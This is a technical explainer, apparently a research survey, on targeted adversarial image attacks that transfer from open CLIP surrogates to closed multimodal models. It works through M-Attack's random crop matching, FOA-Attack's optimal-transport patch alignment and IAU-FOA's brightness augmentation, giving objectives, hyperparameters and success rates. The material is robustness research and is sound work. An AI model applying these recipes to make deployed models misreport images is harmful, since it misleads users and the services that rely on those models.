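# Random local crop matching to target embeddings in attacks on closed multimodal models

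## Background: steering closed models with altered images

Multimodal models accept pictures along with text and reply in text. Commercial examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers do not publish the internals, so an outsider can only send in a picture and read the reply. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a model misread it. In an untargeted attack the attacker accepts any misreading, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses it beforehand. For example, a person might still see a castle in the altered picture while the model describes a bowl of fruit. The clean picture that the attacker alters is the source image, and the picture whose content the attacker wants the model to report is the target image.

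Targeted attacks on closed models performed poorly until March 2025, when *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack. M-Attack compares random crops of the altered source image with the target image, whereas most earlier attacks compared the whole images. This change raised the success rate on some commercial models from under half of attempts to most of them, and much of the later research is about why this helped.

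### From pixels to features

A multimodal model's vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, which the language part processes instead of pixels. In most current designs, the encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into equal squares, called patches, and computes one vector, the patch token, for each. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens at a patch size of 16 and 49 at a patch size of 32. The transformer also has one extra vector, the CLS token, which collects information from all the patches. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the CLS token as the picture's global feature and the patch tokens as the carriers of local detail.

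The best-known open encoders belong to the CLIP family. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that its developers trained together on pairs of pictures and captions, so that a picture and its own caption end up with similar vectors. Such a vector is an embedding. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a^{\top}b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

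which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) explains, this is enough to classify pictures without further training: embed the picture, embed a list of candidate labels, and choose the label with the highest cosine similarity.

Multimodal models differ in how they pass the encoder's features to the language model. Flamingo and BLIP-2 use learnable queries to extract visual information from the features, while LLaVA uses a projection layer to align them with the language model's text embeddings. In both designs, the language model relies on the encoder for information about the image, so if an altered image of a castle produces the features of a fruit bowl, the model will probably describe fruit.

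An experiment in *Robust CLIP* (2024) supports this explanation for open models. Adversarial images computed on OpenFlamingo transferred well to LLaVA, and vice versa. The two models have different language models and connecting parts, but both used a CLIP encoder. The transfer failed when the receiving model used the paper's own CLIP encoder, which was hardened against adversarial images. The weakness therefore lay largely in the shared encoder. Nobody outside the companies knows which encoders GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude use, so the experiment does not by itself explain why attacks transfer to them.

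### What the attacker knows and may change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) specifies an attack by what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and how much the attacker may change the image. The attacks discussed here are fairly similar in all three respects.

The attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model under attack, the victim model. All computation happens on surrogate encoders, which are open vision models, often CLIP models, whose weights anyone can download. When an image computed only on surrogates also works on the victim, researchers speak of transfer. (A different kind of attack sends the victim many trial images and learns from its replies. That costs many calls, and pure transfer attacks do without it.)

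The attacker wants the model to give a specific wrong description, which is much harder to get than just any wrong description. *Chain of Attack* (2024) compared the two goals on open models and found it much easier to make large models give unrelated answers than chosen ones.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how far each pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 lets each value move up or down by at most 16, about 6% of the range. Zhao and colleagues used a budget of 8, which they called the most common setting in the literature. Most work on commercial models uses 16.

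### Matching the whole image

The baseline from which the crop methods depart has a short formula. Let $X_s$ be the source image, $X_t$ the target image, $\delta$ the alteration and $f$ a surrogate encoder that returns one embedding for a whole picture. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(f(X_s+\delta),\,f(X_t)\big),$$

the permitted alteration that brings the embedding of the altered source image closest to that of the target image. Because the encoder's weights are open, its gradient is available, and the gradient gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the similarity. The attack moves all pixels a little in those directions, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this some hundreds of times.

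Zhao and colleagues introduced this objective for multimodal models under the name AttackVLM. They compared two ways of using a target sentence. The first matches the altered image directly to the sentence's text embedding. The second has an image generator draw the sentence, then matches the altered image to the drawing. The direct method looked far better on the surrogate itself. With CLIP ViT-B/32, it raised the similarity between image and target sentence to 0.570, against 0.302 for the method that used a drawing. This is unsurprising, since the direct method maximises that similarity.

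On victim models, matching to a picture worked better than matching to text, the reverse of the order on the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues compared each victim's answer with the target sentence using CLIP's text encoders. For BLIP-2, the average similarity was 0.452 with an unaltered image, 0.483 after matching to text and 0.543 after matching to a picture. For MiniGPT-4, it was 0.417, 0.443 and 0.522. They suspected that matching to text overfitted, meaning that it relied on peculiarities of the surrogate that other models do not share. In later work on crops, a better score on the surrogate also goes along with worse transfer.

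AttackVLM was weaker than its headline examples suggest. On LLaVA, the second-largest model tested, matching the altered image to a target picture raised the score only from 0.388 to 0.400. Zhao and colleagues tested only open models, so that others could reproduce the work, and had no results for commercial ones.

### First trials on commercial models

Those came in September 2023, when Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Their main attack had no target. It pushed the embedding of the altered image as far as possible from that of the clean one, summed over three surrogate encoders:

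$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i}\big\|f_i(X_s+\delta)-f_i(X_s)\big\|_2^2 .$$

SSA-CWA combines two existing techniques to make the result less dependent on the surrogates. The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) varies the image's frequency content during the computation. The common weakness attack (CWA), which Huanran Chen and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), searches for alterations that work on all surrogates at once and keep working when conditions change slightly.

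At a budget of 16, Bard named the wrong main object in 22 of 100 altered images and refused 5. The same images fooled GPT-4V in 45% of cases, Bing Chat in 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86%. Bing Chat rejected a further 30% because it detected noise in them. Dong and colleagues also tried a targeted version that ran through complete open multimodal models, including the language part, and pushed them towards a chosen sentence. It made Bard err on the main object in only 10% of cases. They suggested that this was because vision encoders resemble each other from one system to the next, while a commercial language model is far larger than the open ones. That explanation has held up reasonably well. None of these figures measures control over the answer, because any wrong main object counts as a success, such as "a woman's face" for a panda, even if the attacker wanted a different answer.

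Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a network for targeted attacks in *AnyAttack*. It produces the alteration in a single pass, which avoids optimising each image separately. The network takes the target image's CLIP embedding and outputs a noise pattern. During training, this noise is added to an unrelated image, and the network learns to bring the noisy image's embedding close to the target's and away from those of the other images in the batch. They trained it on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, then fine-tuned it with additional surrogate encoders. Once trained, the network can move any source image's embedding towards that of any target image.

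Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models with 100 target images, asking the victim model whether a text describing the target was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the altered image. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose one of the first two answers in 31% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 38%, compared with 0 to 2% for AttackVLM. The test is lenient because the victim reads the target text before answering and partial relevance counts in full. The comparison also gives no rate for unaltered images, so the victim may have given some of those answers without the attack. A victim that describes the image in its own words has more chances to identify it correctly.

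### The usual test set and two scores

Free-form descriptions are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers. *XSPA* (2026), a paper on very sparse alterations, notes that exact matching and word-overlap scores often miss changes of meaning in open-ended answers. Li and colleagues chose two scores that use a language model as grader, and later papers adopted them.

The attack success rate (ASR) is measured by having the victim model describe the altered source image and, separately, the target image. A judge model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. By default, a rating above 0.3 counts as a success.

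To compute the keyword matching rate (KMR), people first label each target image with a few keywords. GPT-4o then checks which keywords appear, literally or as near-synonyms, in the victim model's description of the altered image. KMR has three levels, which require at least a quarter (a), half (b) or all (c) of the keywords to match. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the output by hand.

In their example, a target image has the keywords "kid", "eating" and "cake". If the victim describes the altered image as "a child at a table with a birthday cake", "child" matches "kid" and "cake" also matches, but nothing matches "eating". Matching two of the three keywords passes levels a and b but fails level c. If the victim describes the real target image as "a boy eating chocolate cake", the judge should score the two descriptions well above 0.3, so the attack also counts towards the ASR.

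The 0.3 threshold is generous. The judge's instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to texts with the same general theme but different descriptions, so a victim model's description of a dessert buffet might well pass. In Li and colleagues' test of AnyAttack on GPT-4o over 1,000 images, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the success rate from 41.9% to 8.2%. Jia and colleagues use 0.5, so their success rates are not directly comparable with rates at 0.3.

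The source images usually come from a competition on adversarial attacks and defences at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. Li and colleagues drew 100 of them, resized them to 224 by 224 pixels and gave each a target image. Dong and colleagues had used 100 images from the same set. Jia and colleagues extended the test to 1,000 source images and chose the targets at random from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

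### Why the earlier attacks fell short

Both groups reran the older methods on newer commercial models, at a budget of 16. The ASR figures below are percentages. Those for AttackVLM are for ViT-g-14, the largest of the three CLIP surrogates the groups tried.

| Attack | Rerun by | Threshold, pairs | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | Li and colleagues | 0.3, 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
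| AttackVLM | Jia and colleagues | 0.5, 1,000 | 39.7 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| SSA-CWA | Li and colleagues | 0.3, 100 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| SSA-CWA | Jia and colleagues | 0.5, 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| AnyAttack | Li and colleagues | 0.3, 100 | 42 | 48 | 23 |
| AnyAttack | Jia and colleagues | 0.5, 1,000 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

The two accounts of AnyAttack agree when the threshold is the same, since Li and colleagues' 1,000-image count at 0.5 gives identical figures. SSA-CWA does badly in both, as expected of a method whose best result on Bard involved no target. The AttackVLM results are inconsistent. A stricter threshold can only lower a success rate, yet AttackVLM's rate on GPT-4o is nearly 40% under the stricter test and 2% under the looser one. Jia and colleagues' own keyword scores, on 100 images, also fit poorly with the higher figure, as only 7% of AttackVLM's images yielded even one target keyword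 on GPT-4o. Different target images or implementations might explain the gap. Until someone resolves it, plain whole-image matching with a strong surrogate may be a better attack than M-Attack's comparison suggests.

Li and colleagues also read through the failures. Many of the victims' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". They report the share of vague answers among failed attacks, in per cent:

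| Victim model | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 13 | 21 |
| Claude-3.5 | 11 | 13 | 29 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 45 | 76 | 75 |

Their text says vague answers made up "around 20%" of the failures, which matches the result for SSA-CWA on GPT-4o but few of the other results. Vague answers made up between nearly half and three quarters of the failures on Gemini-2.0, and they were rare for AttackVLM on GPT-4o. Dong and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when GPT-4V tended to give vague descriptions of altered images, whereas Bing Chat refused to answer.

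From this, Li and colleagues concluded that the older alterations lacked detail. They argued that an alteration spread almost evenly over the picture carries no clear content from the target, so the victim model's answer either leaves it out or mentions something odd without identifying it. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the vague answers may simply reflect how much each attack disturbed the picture. Li and colleagues measured an average pixel change of about 3.5% of the range under AttackVLM, 4.8% under AnyAttack and 5.9% under SSA-CWA, and vague answers from GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 increase in the same order. A model might call a heavily disturbed image "blurry" simply because it looks blurry. Still, the explanation led Li and colleagues to try making small regions of the source image resemble the target, rather than only the picture as a whole.

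## How random crops are matched to a target embedding

M-Attack keeps most of whole-image matching, including the surrogate encoders, the cosine similarity and the limit on pixel changes. But at every step, it gives the encoders a different random crop of the altered image, enlarged to full size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had already matched source images to target images, and they present the cropping and an analysis of why it helps as their own contribution.

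### One step of the attack

Suppose the source image shows a castle, the target image shows a bowl of fruit, and both measure 224 by 224 pixels. Each step of the attack crops a random rectangle from the current, partly altered castle picture. The crop scale in M-Attack runs from 0.5 to 1.0, so the rectangle covers at least half of the picture. If it covers 60% and happens to be square, its side is about 173 pixels. The attack enlarges the crop to 224 by 224, and each surrogate encoder turns it into an embedding. The attack measures how close each embedding is to the target's embedding in the same encoder, then averages this similarity over all the encoders.

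In the notation of Li and colleagues, slightly simplified, $T_s$ is the operation that cuts and enlarges a piece of the source image, and $T_t$ is the corresponding operation on the target image. At step $i$ these give the pieces $\hat x_i^s=T_s(X_s+\delta)$ and $\hat x_i^t=T_t(X_t)$. With $m$ surrogate encoders $f_1,\dots,f_m$, the quantity to increase is

$$\mathcal{M}_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(\hat x_i^s),\,f_j(\hat x_i^t)\big).$$

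The attack raises $\mathcal{M}_i$ with the same kind of gradient step as whole-image matching, moving each pixel in the crop a small fixed distance. In the paper's main setting, the budget is 16 and the attack takes 300 steps, each with a new random crop.

Each step changes only the pixels inside the current crop, because pixels outside it don't affect the crop's embedding and so have zero gradient. In the example, a step changes about 30,000 of the castle picture's 50,176 pixels, whereas whole-image matching changes all of them. M-Attack therefore builds its alteration from several hundred overlapping pieces, each of which has to look like the target when an encoder receives it on its own.

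"Local" here refers to the crop, not to patch tokens. Jia and colleagues point out that M-Attack, like most attacks of this type, compares global features. This is because the encoder reduces each enlarged crop to one vector. However, the enlargement changes what each patch contains. A crop with half the picture's area is enlarged about 1.4 times in each direction, so a patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers only about 11 by 11 pixels of the original. The patch borders also fall in different places from one step to the next.

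The cropping operation is standard. *RandomResizedCrop*, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, cuts out a rectangle of random area and shape and resizes it. Developers commonly use it to vary the pictures on which they train image classifiers. By default, the rectangle covers 8% to 100% of the picture, and its ratio of width to height ranges from 3/4 to 4/3. M-Attack's lower limit on area is 50%. Li and colleagues state the range of areas but not the range of shapes.

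### Four ways to pair the images

The attacker can crop either image, both or neither, which gives four pairings:

| Pairing | Source side | Target side | What changes at random from step to step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-global | whole image | whole image | nothing |
| Global-local | whole image | crop | the embedding to match |
| Local-global | crop | whole image | the part of the source image that moves |
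| Local-local | crop | crop | both |

Global-global matching compares whole images. If $T_s$ and $T_t$ return their images uncropped, the formula above becomes the baseline objective, averaged over several encoders. With a single encoder, it is AttackVLM's objective. Fixing the crop scale at 1.0 has the same effect, because every crop is then the full image. Since M-Attack includes the baseline as a special case, researchers can test the value of cropping by changing the crops and keeping the encoders, budget and number of steps the same.

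Accounts of M-Attack differ on which pairing it uses. The Li and colleagues abstract describes local-global matching, in which a crop of the altered image is aligned with the target image. Their conference slides allow either local-global or local-local. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, describe M-Attack as matching two random crops at every step, which is local-local. That paper introduced the successor, M-Attack-V2, and shares several authors with the original. (Its first author is not the Zhao of AttackVLM.)

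In the M-Attack-V2 paper, Zhao and colleagues explain that a source crop determines which view of the altered picture receives the update, while a target crop changes the embedding that view moves towards. If a crop of the fruit picture contains half the bowl and a stretch of tablecloth, the castle picture moves towards half a bowl and a tablecloth for that step. An unlucky crop might leave out most of the fruit. For this reason, they regard heavy cropping of the target as a weakness of M-Attack, although they accept that some variation in the target embedding is useful.

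The formula does not link the positions of the two crops. Local-local matching may match the upper left of the castle picture to the lower right of the fruit picture at one step and to the middle of the fruit picture at the next. It therefore does not copy the target's layout onto the source region by region, although its name might suggest that it does.

In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues rewrite the problem as an average over all possible crops:

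$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T_s,T_t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(T_s(X_s+\delta)),\,f_j(T_t(X_t))\big)\right].$$

This is their expression in the notation used here, with cosine similarity as the measure. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of the crops. At each step, M-Attack draws one pair of crops and updates the image to make that pair more similar. It never computes the average itself, and relies on many steps to even out the randomness of the draws. Zhao and colleagues found that successive crops give almost unrelated gradients, so this works less smoothly than one might expect.

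M-Attack optimises crops of the picture, although the victim model receives the whole picture. Much of this is still close to whole-image matching. If the crop area is equally likely to take any value between 50% and 100%, one crop in five, or about 60 of the 300, covers more than 90% of the picture, and the rest give closer views.

### Two conditions on the crops

Li and colleagues set two conditions for a useful collection of crops. Any two crops should overlap, and each should add some area that the other lacks. For crops $\hat x_i$ and $\hat x_j$, regarded as regions of the same picture, this means

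$$\hat x_i\cap\hat x_j\neq\varnothing
\quad\text{and}\quad
|\hat x_i\cup\hat x_j|>\max\big(|\hat x_i|,|\hat x_j|\big),$$

where the bars denote area. The second condition fails when one crop lies completely inside the other.

According to Li and colleagues, the area shared by successive crops keeps the meaning consistent from one step to the next, because the updates work on some of the same content, while the new area adds detail. Very large crops overlap almost completely, so each adds little new area. If every crop is the full image, the method becomes whole-image matching. Very small crops add plenty of new area but may not overlap at all.

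Suppose a square crop of side $s$ is placed inside a square picture of side 1, with every position equally likely. A crop with 50% of the picture's area has side $s=\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$. Its left edge lies between 0 and 0.29 and its right edge between 0.71 and 1, so it always covers the strip from 0.29 to 0.71. The same holds vertically. Every crop of this size therefore contains the central square of side 0.41, which is 17% of the picture, and any two crops overlap in at least that square.

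A square crop covering 10% of the image's area has a side of only 0.32, taking the image's side as 1. Two such crops can sit in opposite corners without touching, so no part of the picture lies in every crop. To cover the central point horizontally, the crop's left edge must fall between 0.18 and 0.50, out of a possible range from 0 to 0.68, which happens 46% of the time. The crop must also cover the point vertically, so the chance of covering it is $0.46^2$, or about 21%.

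The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Crop area | Side | Share of the picture inside every crop | Pairs of crops with no overlap | Chance that a crop covers the central point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.87 | 54% | none | 100% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 17% | none | 100% |
| 25% | 0.50 | only the central point | none, though two may barely touch | 100% |
| 10% | 0.32 | nothing | about half | 21% |

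Square crops are certain to meet the first condition if each covers more than a quarter of the picture. With PyTorch's default range of shapes, each must cover more than a third. M-Attack's minimum of one half is enough in both cases, so any two crops overlap. At that minimum, however, PyTorch's default shapes allow a side as short as 0.61 of the picture's side, which reduces the area common to all crops from 17% of the picture to 5%.

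M-Attack meets the second condition less reliably because its crops cover between 50% and 100% of the image's area, so a larger crop often contains a smaller one. This happens in about 35% of pairs if the crops are square and all areas in that range are equally likely. It could not happen between crops in different positions if every crop had exactly half the area. The crops therefore usually meet the conditions, but M-Attack does not enforce them. This may not harm the attack, because when one crop contains another, the encoder still receives the shared content at a different magnification, which the second condition does not count as new.

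### Why the centre receives more updates

Li and colleagues also say that the alteration concentrates in the centre of the picture, and the geometry of cropping explains part of this for any picture and any encoder. Over 300 steps with square crops covering between 50% and 100% of the picture's area, the central pixels fall inside every crop and so are included in all 300 updates. A pixel one tenth of the way in from both the left and the top edge is included in about 180, and a pixel in the extreme corner in only a few.

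More updates do not necessarily change a pixel more, however. In M-Attack's usual setting, which the M-Attack-V2 paper by Zhao and colleagues reuses for its comparison, each update moves a pixel by 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, and sixteen moves in the same direction use up the budget. A pixel with 180 updates can therefore change as much as one with 300, and only a narrow band near the edges and corners gets too few updates for a full-sized change. If the alteration is visibly stronger over a wider central area, part of the cause must be that updates there push pixels in the same direction more often, which the crop geometry alone does not show.

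The average size of the alteration is also weak evidence that M-Attack concentrates its changes where they matter. In their comparison on current commercial models, Zhao and colleagues measured an average pixel change of 3.0% of the range for M-Attack, against 3.4 to 3.6% for AttackVLM. The lower average is consistent with an alteration that spares the edges, but also with one whose successive updates partly cancel out. A pixel that moved up or down by 1 at random at every step, within a budget of 16, would end up on average about 3.2% of the range away from its original value. M-Attack's alterations are clearly more than random noise, since victim models describe the target.

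### The original explanation of transfer

Li and colleagues explain why crops help by starting with the failures of older attacks. In their slides, besides the vague answers and the evenly spread alterations, they blame relying too much on global similarity. In their view, an alteration can make two whole-image embeddings more similar without containing anything that another model would recognise as the target. Forcing each crop to match should make this harder, because the evidence for "fruit" must then appear in many parts of the picture.

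Li and colleagues also claim that cropping encodes explicit "semantic details" in local regions and concentrates the changes on "semantically rich areas", and that these details carry over to commercial models. The surrogate ensemble has a supporting role. According to the slides, encoders with different patch sizes capture different scales, from whole objects to details, and combining them makes the target's content more coherent.

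The attack rewards alterations that make the picture resemble the target at many positions and magnifications, whereas whole-image matching rewards resemblance in one fixed view. An alteration that works only when the patch borders fall in a particular place will score badly on most crops. The surviving alterations therefore probably depend less on the peculiarities of the surrogate models, which would help against an unknown victim model that may resize or divide the picture differently.

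The claim about semantically rich areas is harder to accept as stated, because M-Attack chooses its crops without regard to their content. The centre gets the most updates whether it contains the main subject or empty sky. In everyday photographs the main subject is often near the middle, so the central area is usually also the semantically rich one, and a success rate averaged over such photographs can't be used to separate the two explanations. Source images with the main subject near an edge would be a better test, because the useful changes would then be in different places under each explanation.

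The word "detail" raises a similar difficulty in local-global matching. Each encoder provides only one embedding of the whole fruit picture, as in whole-image matching, so the attack has no additional information about individual pieces of fruit. It pushes every part of the castle picture towards that same embedding, which may well produce several fruit-like shapes in different places. Those shapes could be small and recognisable, and in that sense detailed, without corresponding to details of the target image. Only the pairings that crop the target add information about its parts, but they also make the goal less stable.

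A simpler possible explanation is that random crops prevent overfitting. People who train image classifiers crop their training pictures for this reason, and M-Attack may benefit similarly, because cropping discards alterations that suit only one exact view on one set of encoders. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' explanation, since an alteration may survive many crops because it looks like fruit. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about other random changes to the picture, such as rotation, which should bring much of the same benefit as crops if variety of views is what matters, but much less if local content is.

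## Matching patch features by optimal transport

M-Attack compares only global features, so it has no separate information about the apples, the bowl or the tablecloth in the target image. Jia and colleagues proposed FOA-Attack in May 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. It keeps M-Attack's crops and global comparison and adds a comparison between patch tokens. If crops help because they bring out local content, as Li and colleagues believe, then direct information about the target's parts should help further.

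### The two losses of FOA-Attack

The global part is the familiar cosine similarity, turned into a loss that the attack reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{coa}}=1-\cos(X,Y),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the global features of the altered source image and the target image.

FOA-Attack starts with all the patch tokens, many of which are nearly alike, such as those of neighbouring squares of sky. It condenses them with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with $n$ provisional centres, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Jia and colleagues use three centres per picture and try again with five if the attack fails.

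A centre does not record where its patches were, which is convenient because the castle and the fruit bowl have different layouts. But it also does not record how many patches it represents. All centres have the same weight, so ten patches along the edge of a plate can count as much as 150 patches of fruit.

The attack then has to decide which centre of the altered image should move towards which centre of the target image. It treats this as a problem of optimal transport, the cheapest way to move one set of weights onto another. Moving weight from centre $x_a$ of the altered image to centre $y_b$ of the target image costs

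$$C_{ab}=1-\cos(x_a,y_b),$$

which is small when the two are alike. A transport plan $\pi$ lists how much weight goes from each $a$ to each $b$. To find it, FOA-Attack uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternates between two updates,

$$u_a=\frac1n\Big(\sum_b e^{-C_{ab}/\lambda}\,v_b\Big)^{-1},\qquad v_b=\frac1n\Big(\sum_a e^{-C_{ab}/\lambda}\,u_a\Big)^{-1},$$

and then sets $\pi_{ab}=u_a\,e^{-C_{ab}/\lambda}\,v_b$. The regularisation $\lambda$, here 0.1, keeps the plan from being completely one-sided. Raising a pair's cost by 0.1 divides its exponential by about 2.7, so expensive pairs keep a small share.

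The patch loss is the total cost of the plan, and a factor $\eta$ sets its weight beside the global loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fin}}=\sum_{a,b}C_{ab}\,\pi_{ab},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{coa}}+\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fin}}.$$

Jia and colleagues chose $\eta=0.2$ after trying several values on GPT-4o and Claude-3.5; larger values did slightly worse. Their attack adds up the losses of all surrogate encoders, giving more weight to those whose loss is falling slowly.

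Jia and colleagues state the transport problem so that the weights leaving each centre sum to 1, but their updates make them sum to $1/n$. This small inconsistency doesn't affect how the centres are paired, but it changes the loss by a factor of $n$. With the updates, the patch loss is an average transport cost and stays on the same scale when $n$ rises from 3 to 5. With the stated constraints, it would be three or five times as large, and $\eta=0.2$ would act like 0.6 or 1. They probably used the average, since their algorithm repeats the updates.

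### A worked example

Suppose that, partway through an attack, the castle picture has two clusters, walls and sky, and the fruit picture has two, fruit and tablecloth. The costs are:

| | Fruit | Tablecloth |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sky | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The walls are already close to the fruit and the sky is close to the tablecloth. With $\lambda=0.1$, the exponentials for these two pairs are 0.135 and 0.050, while those for the other two are below 0.001. Repeating the updates leads to this plan:

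| | Fruit | Tablecloth |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | 0.497 | 0.003 |
| Sky | 0.003 | 0.497 |

Each row and column of the transport plan sums to 0.5, which is $1/n$ for two clusters. The loss is about 0.25, the average of 0.2 and 0.3 plus a small contribution from the less similar pairs. Reducing the loss moves the wall features towards the fruit features and the sky features towards the tablecloth features.

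Now suppose the sky also resembles the fruit, so matching them costs 0.3, while matching the sky with the tablecloth costs 0.9. Sending the walls to the fruit and the sky to the tablecloth costs $(0.2+0.9)/2=0.55$. The opposite pairing also costs $(0.8+0.3)/2=0.55$, so Sinkhorn puts 0.25 in every cell. Both source clusters resemble the fruit and neither resembles the tablecloth, but half of the weight must still go to the tablecloth because the transport is balanced, meaning that every cluster must send or receive its full share.

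### How the patch loss uses the crops

FOA-Attack's published algorithm takes a random crop of each image at every step, as in local-local matching, and computes the global loss on the two crops but the patch loss on the uncropped images. If implemented as written, the patch loss would have zero gradient, because the algorithm differentiates the total loss with respect to the crop, and a patch loss on the uncropped image does not depend on that crop. The last lines also add the alteration to the crop and return the result as the finished picture, which cannot be right either.

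The pseudo-code is evidently loose, and the code Jia and colleagues ran probably computed both losses on the same crops, as their algorithm for the attack's successor, IAU-FOA, does. If so, the patch tokens also come from enlarged pieces of the picture, and the clusters change from step to step.

### Letting poor matches go

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) introduced IAU-FOA, an extension of FOA-Attack, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They argue that balanced transport forces matches even for clusters with no real counterpart, such as background areas. The resulting gradients may follow accidental similarities in one surrogate encoder that other models do not share.

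IAU-FOA uses unbalanced transport, which replaces the fixed shares with penalties. Let $p_a$ be the weight that leaves source cluster $a$ and $q_b$ the weight that arrives at target cluster $b$. In the notation used above, the plan minimises

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi_{ab}C_{ab}+\lambda\sum_{a,b}\pi_{ab}(\log\pi_{ab}-1)+\sum_a\rho_a\,d\big(p_a\,|\,\tfrac1n\big)+\rho\sum_b d\big(q_b\,|\,\tfrac1n\big),$$

where $d(x\,|\,y)=x\log(x/y)-x+y$ is zero when $x=y$ and grows as they move apart. A cluster can now send or receive less than its share at a price. The price on the target side is the same for all clusters, $\rho=0.2$. On the source side it depends on confidence, which is the cluster's highest similarity to any target cluster. A source cluster with above-average confidence gets a $\rho_a$ above 0.2, and one with a poor best match gets a lower $\rho_a$. The attack finally rescales the plan so that the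 weights sum to 1.

With these settings, the tablecloth in the undecided example receives about 12% of the weight, down from 50%, and the loss falls from 0.55 to about 0.31. The confidence rule contributes little here, because both source clusters have a good match in the fruit.

It has more effect when one source cluster matches the target clusters much worse than the others do. Suppose the walls match the fruit and the tablecloth at costs of 0.2 and 0.3, while the sky matches them at 0.8 and 0.9. Balanced transport gives the sky 50% of the weight. Equal penalties for all clusters reduce this to 12%, and the confidence rule reduces it to about 4%, so the attack does little to align the sky with the target.

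This does not obviously help an attacker, because a target cluster that nothing in the altered picture resembles may be the content still missing, and a source cluster without a counterpart may be one that the attack has not changed yet. Jia and colleagues compared the kinds of transport on Gemini-3.5-Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude-Opus-4.8, using 100 image pairs per model. The average ASR was 82.3% with balanced transport, 82.0% with equal penalties and 86.0% with the confidence rule. Relaxing the shares did not raise the success rate by itself, but the confidence rule produced 11 more successes than balanced transport in 300 attempts.

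A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. In the same paper, the average ASR over six commercial models was 82.2% with six clusters, 79.3% with eight and 85.5% with ten. There is no good reason for eight clusters to be worse than both six and ten, so gaps of three or four points on 100 pairs are probably weak evidence. I think the confidence rule is plausible but weakly supported.

Jia and colleagues also prove a theorem about transport, though only for the balanced kind, which they compare with matching every cluster equally to every other. It assumes that each source cluster has one true counterpart, whose transport cost is lower than that of any other match by at least $\Delta$. With $n$ clusters, at most a share $\lambda\log n/\Delta$ of the weight then goes to wrong pairs. For ten clusters and $\lambda=0.1$, this improves on equal matching only if $\Delta$ is above about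 0.26. The theorem also assumes that moving a cluster towards its true counterpart helps the attack on the victim model more than moving it elsewhere, which is a large part of what an explanation of transfer would have to show. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established these assumptions for any closed model, and that the proof needs further conditions to cover the attack's sign-based steps.

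### Varying brightness and colour

The other addition in IAU-FOA is visual-invariance augmentation. At each step, the attack makes five copies of the altered image and multiplies their pixel values by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In each copy, it also multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. It then averages the gradients from the five copies. The copies imitate changes in exposure and white balance, and the alteration has to work under all of them.

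Removing the brightness augmentation lowered the average ASR over six commercial models from 85.5% to 67.5%, the largest drop in the IAU-FOA ablation. Changing the brightness doesn't move or enlarge any part of the picture, so it doesn't give the encoders a closer view of local content. This result therefore bears on whether crops help through local content or simply through variety.

Some of that drop may come from computing one gradient per step instead of five. Jia and colleagues therefore tried other augmentations with five copies. The best, Admix, which blends a little of other pictures into the image, reached 81.8%. So a quite different kind of variation gives most of the benefit, and the choice of brightness and colour accounts for perhaps four points. These results favour the idea that variety reduces overfitting. They do not show that variety could replace cropping, because Jia and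 colleagues added the augmentations to the rest of the attack and did not test them in place of crops.

### Aligning frequencies instead of clusters

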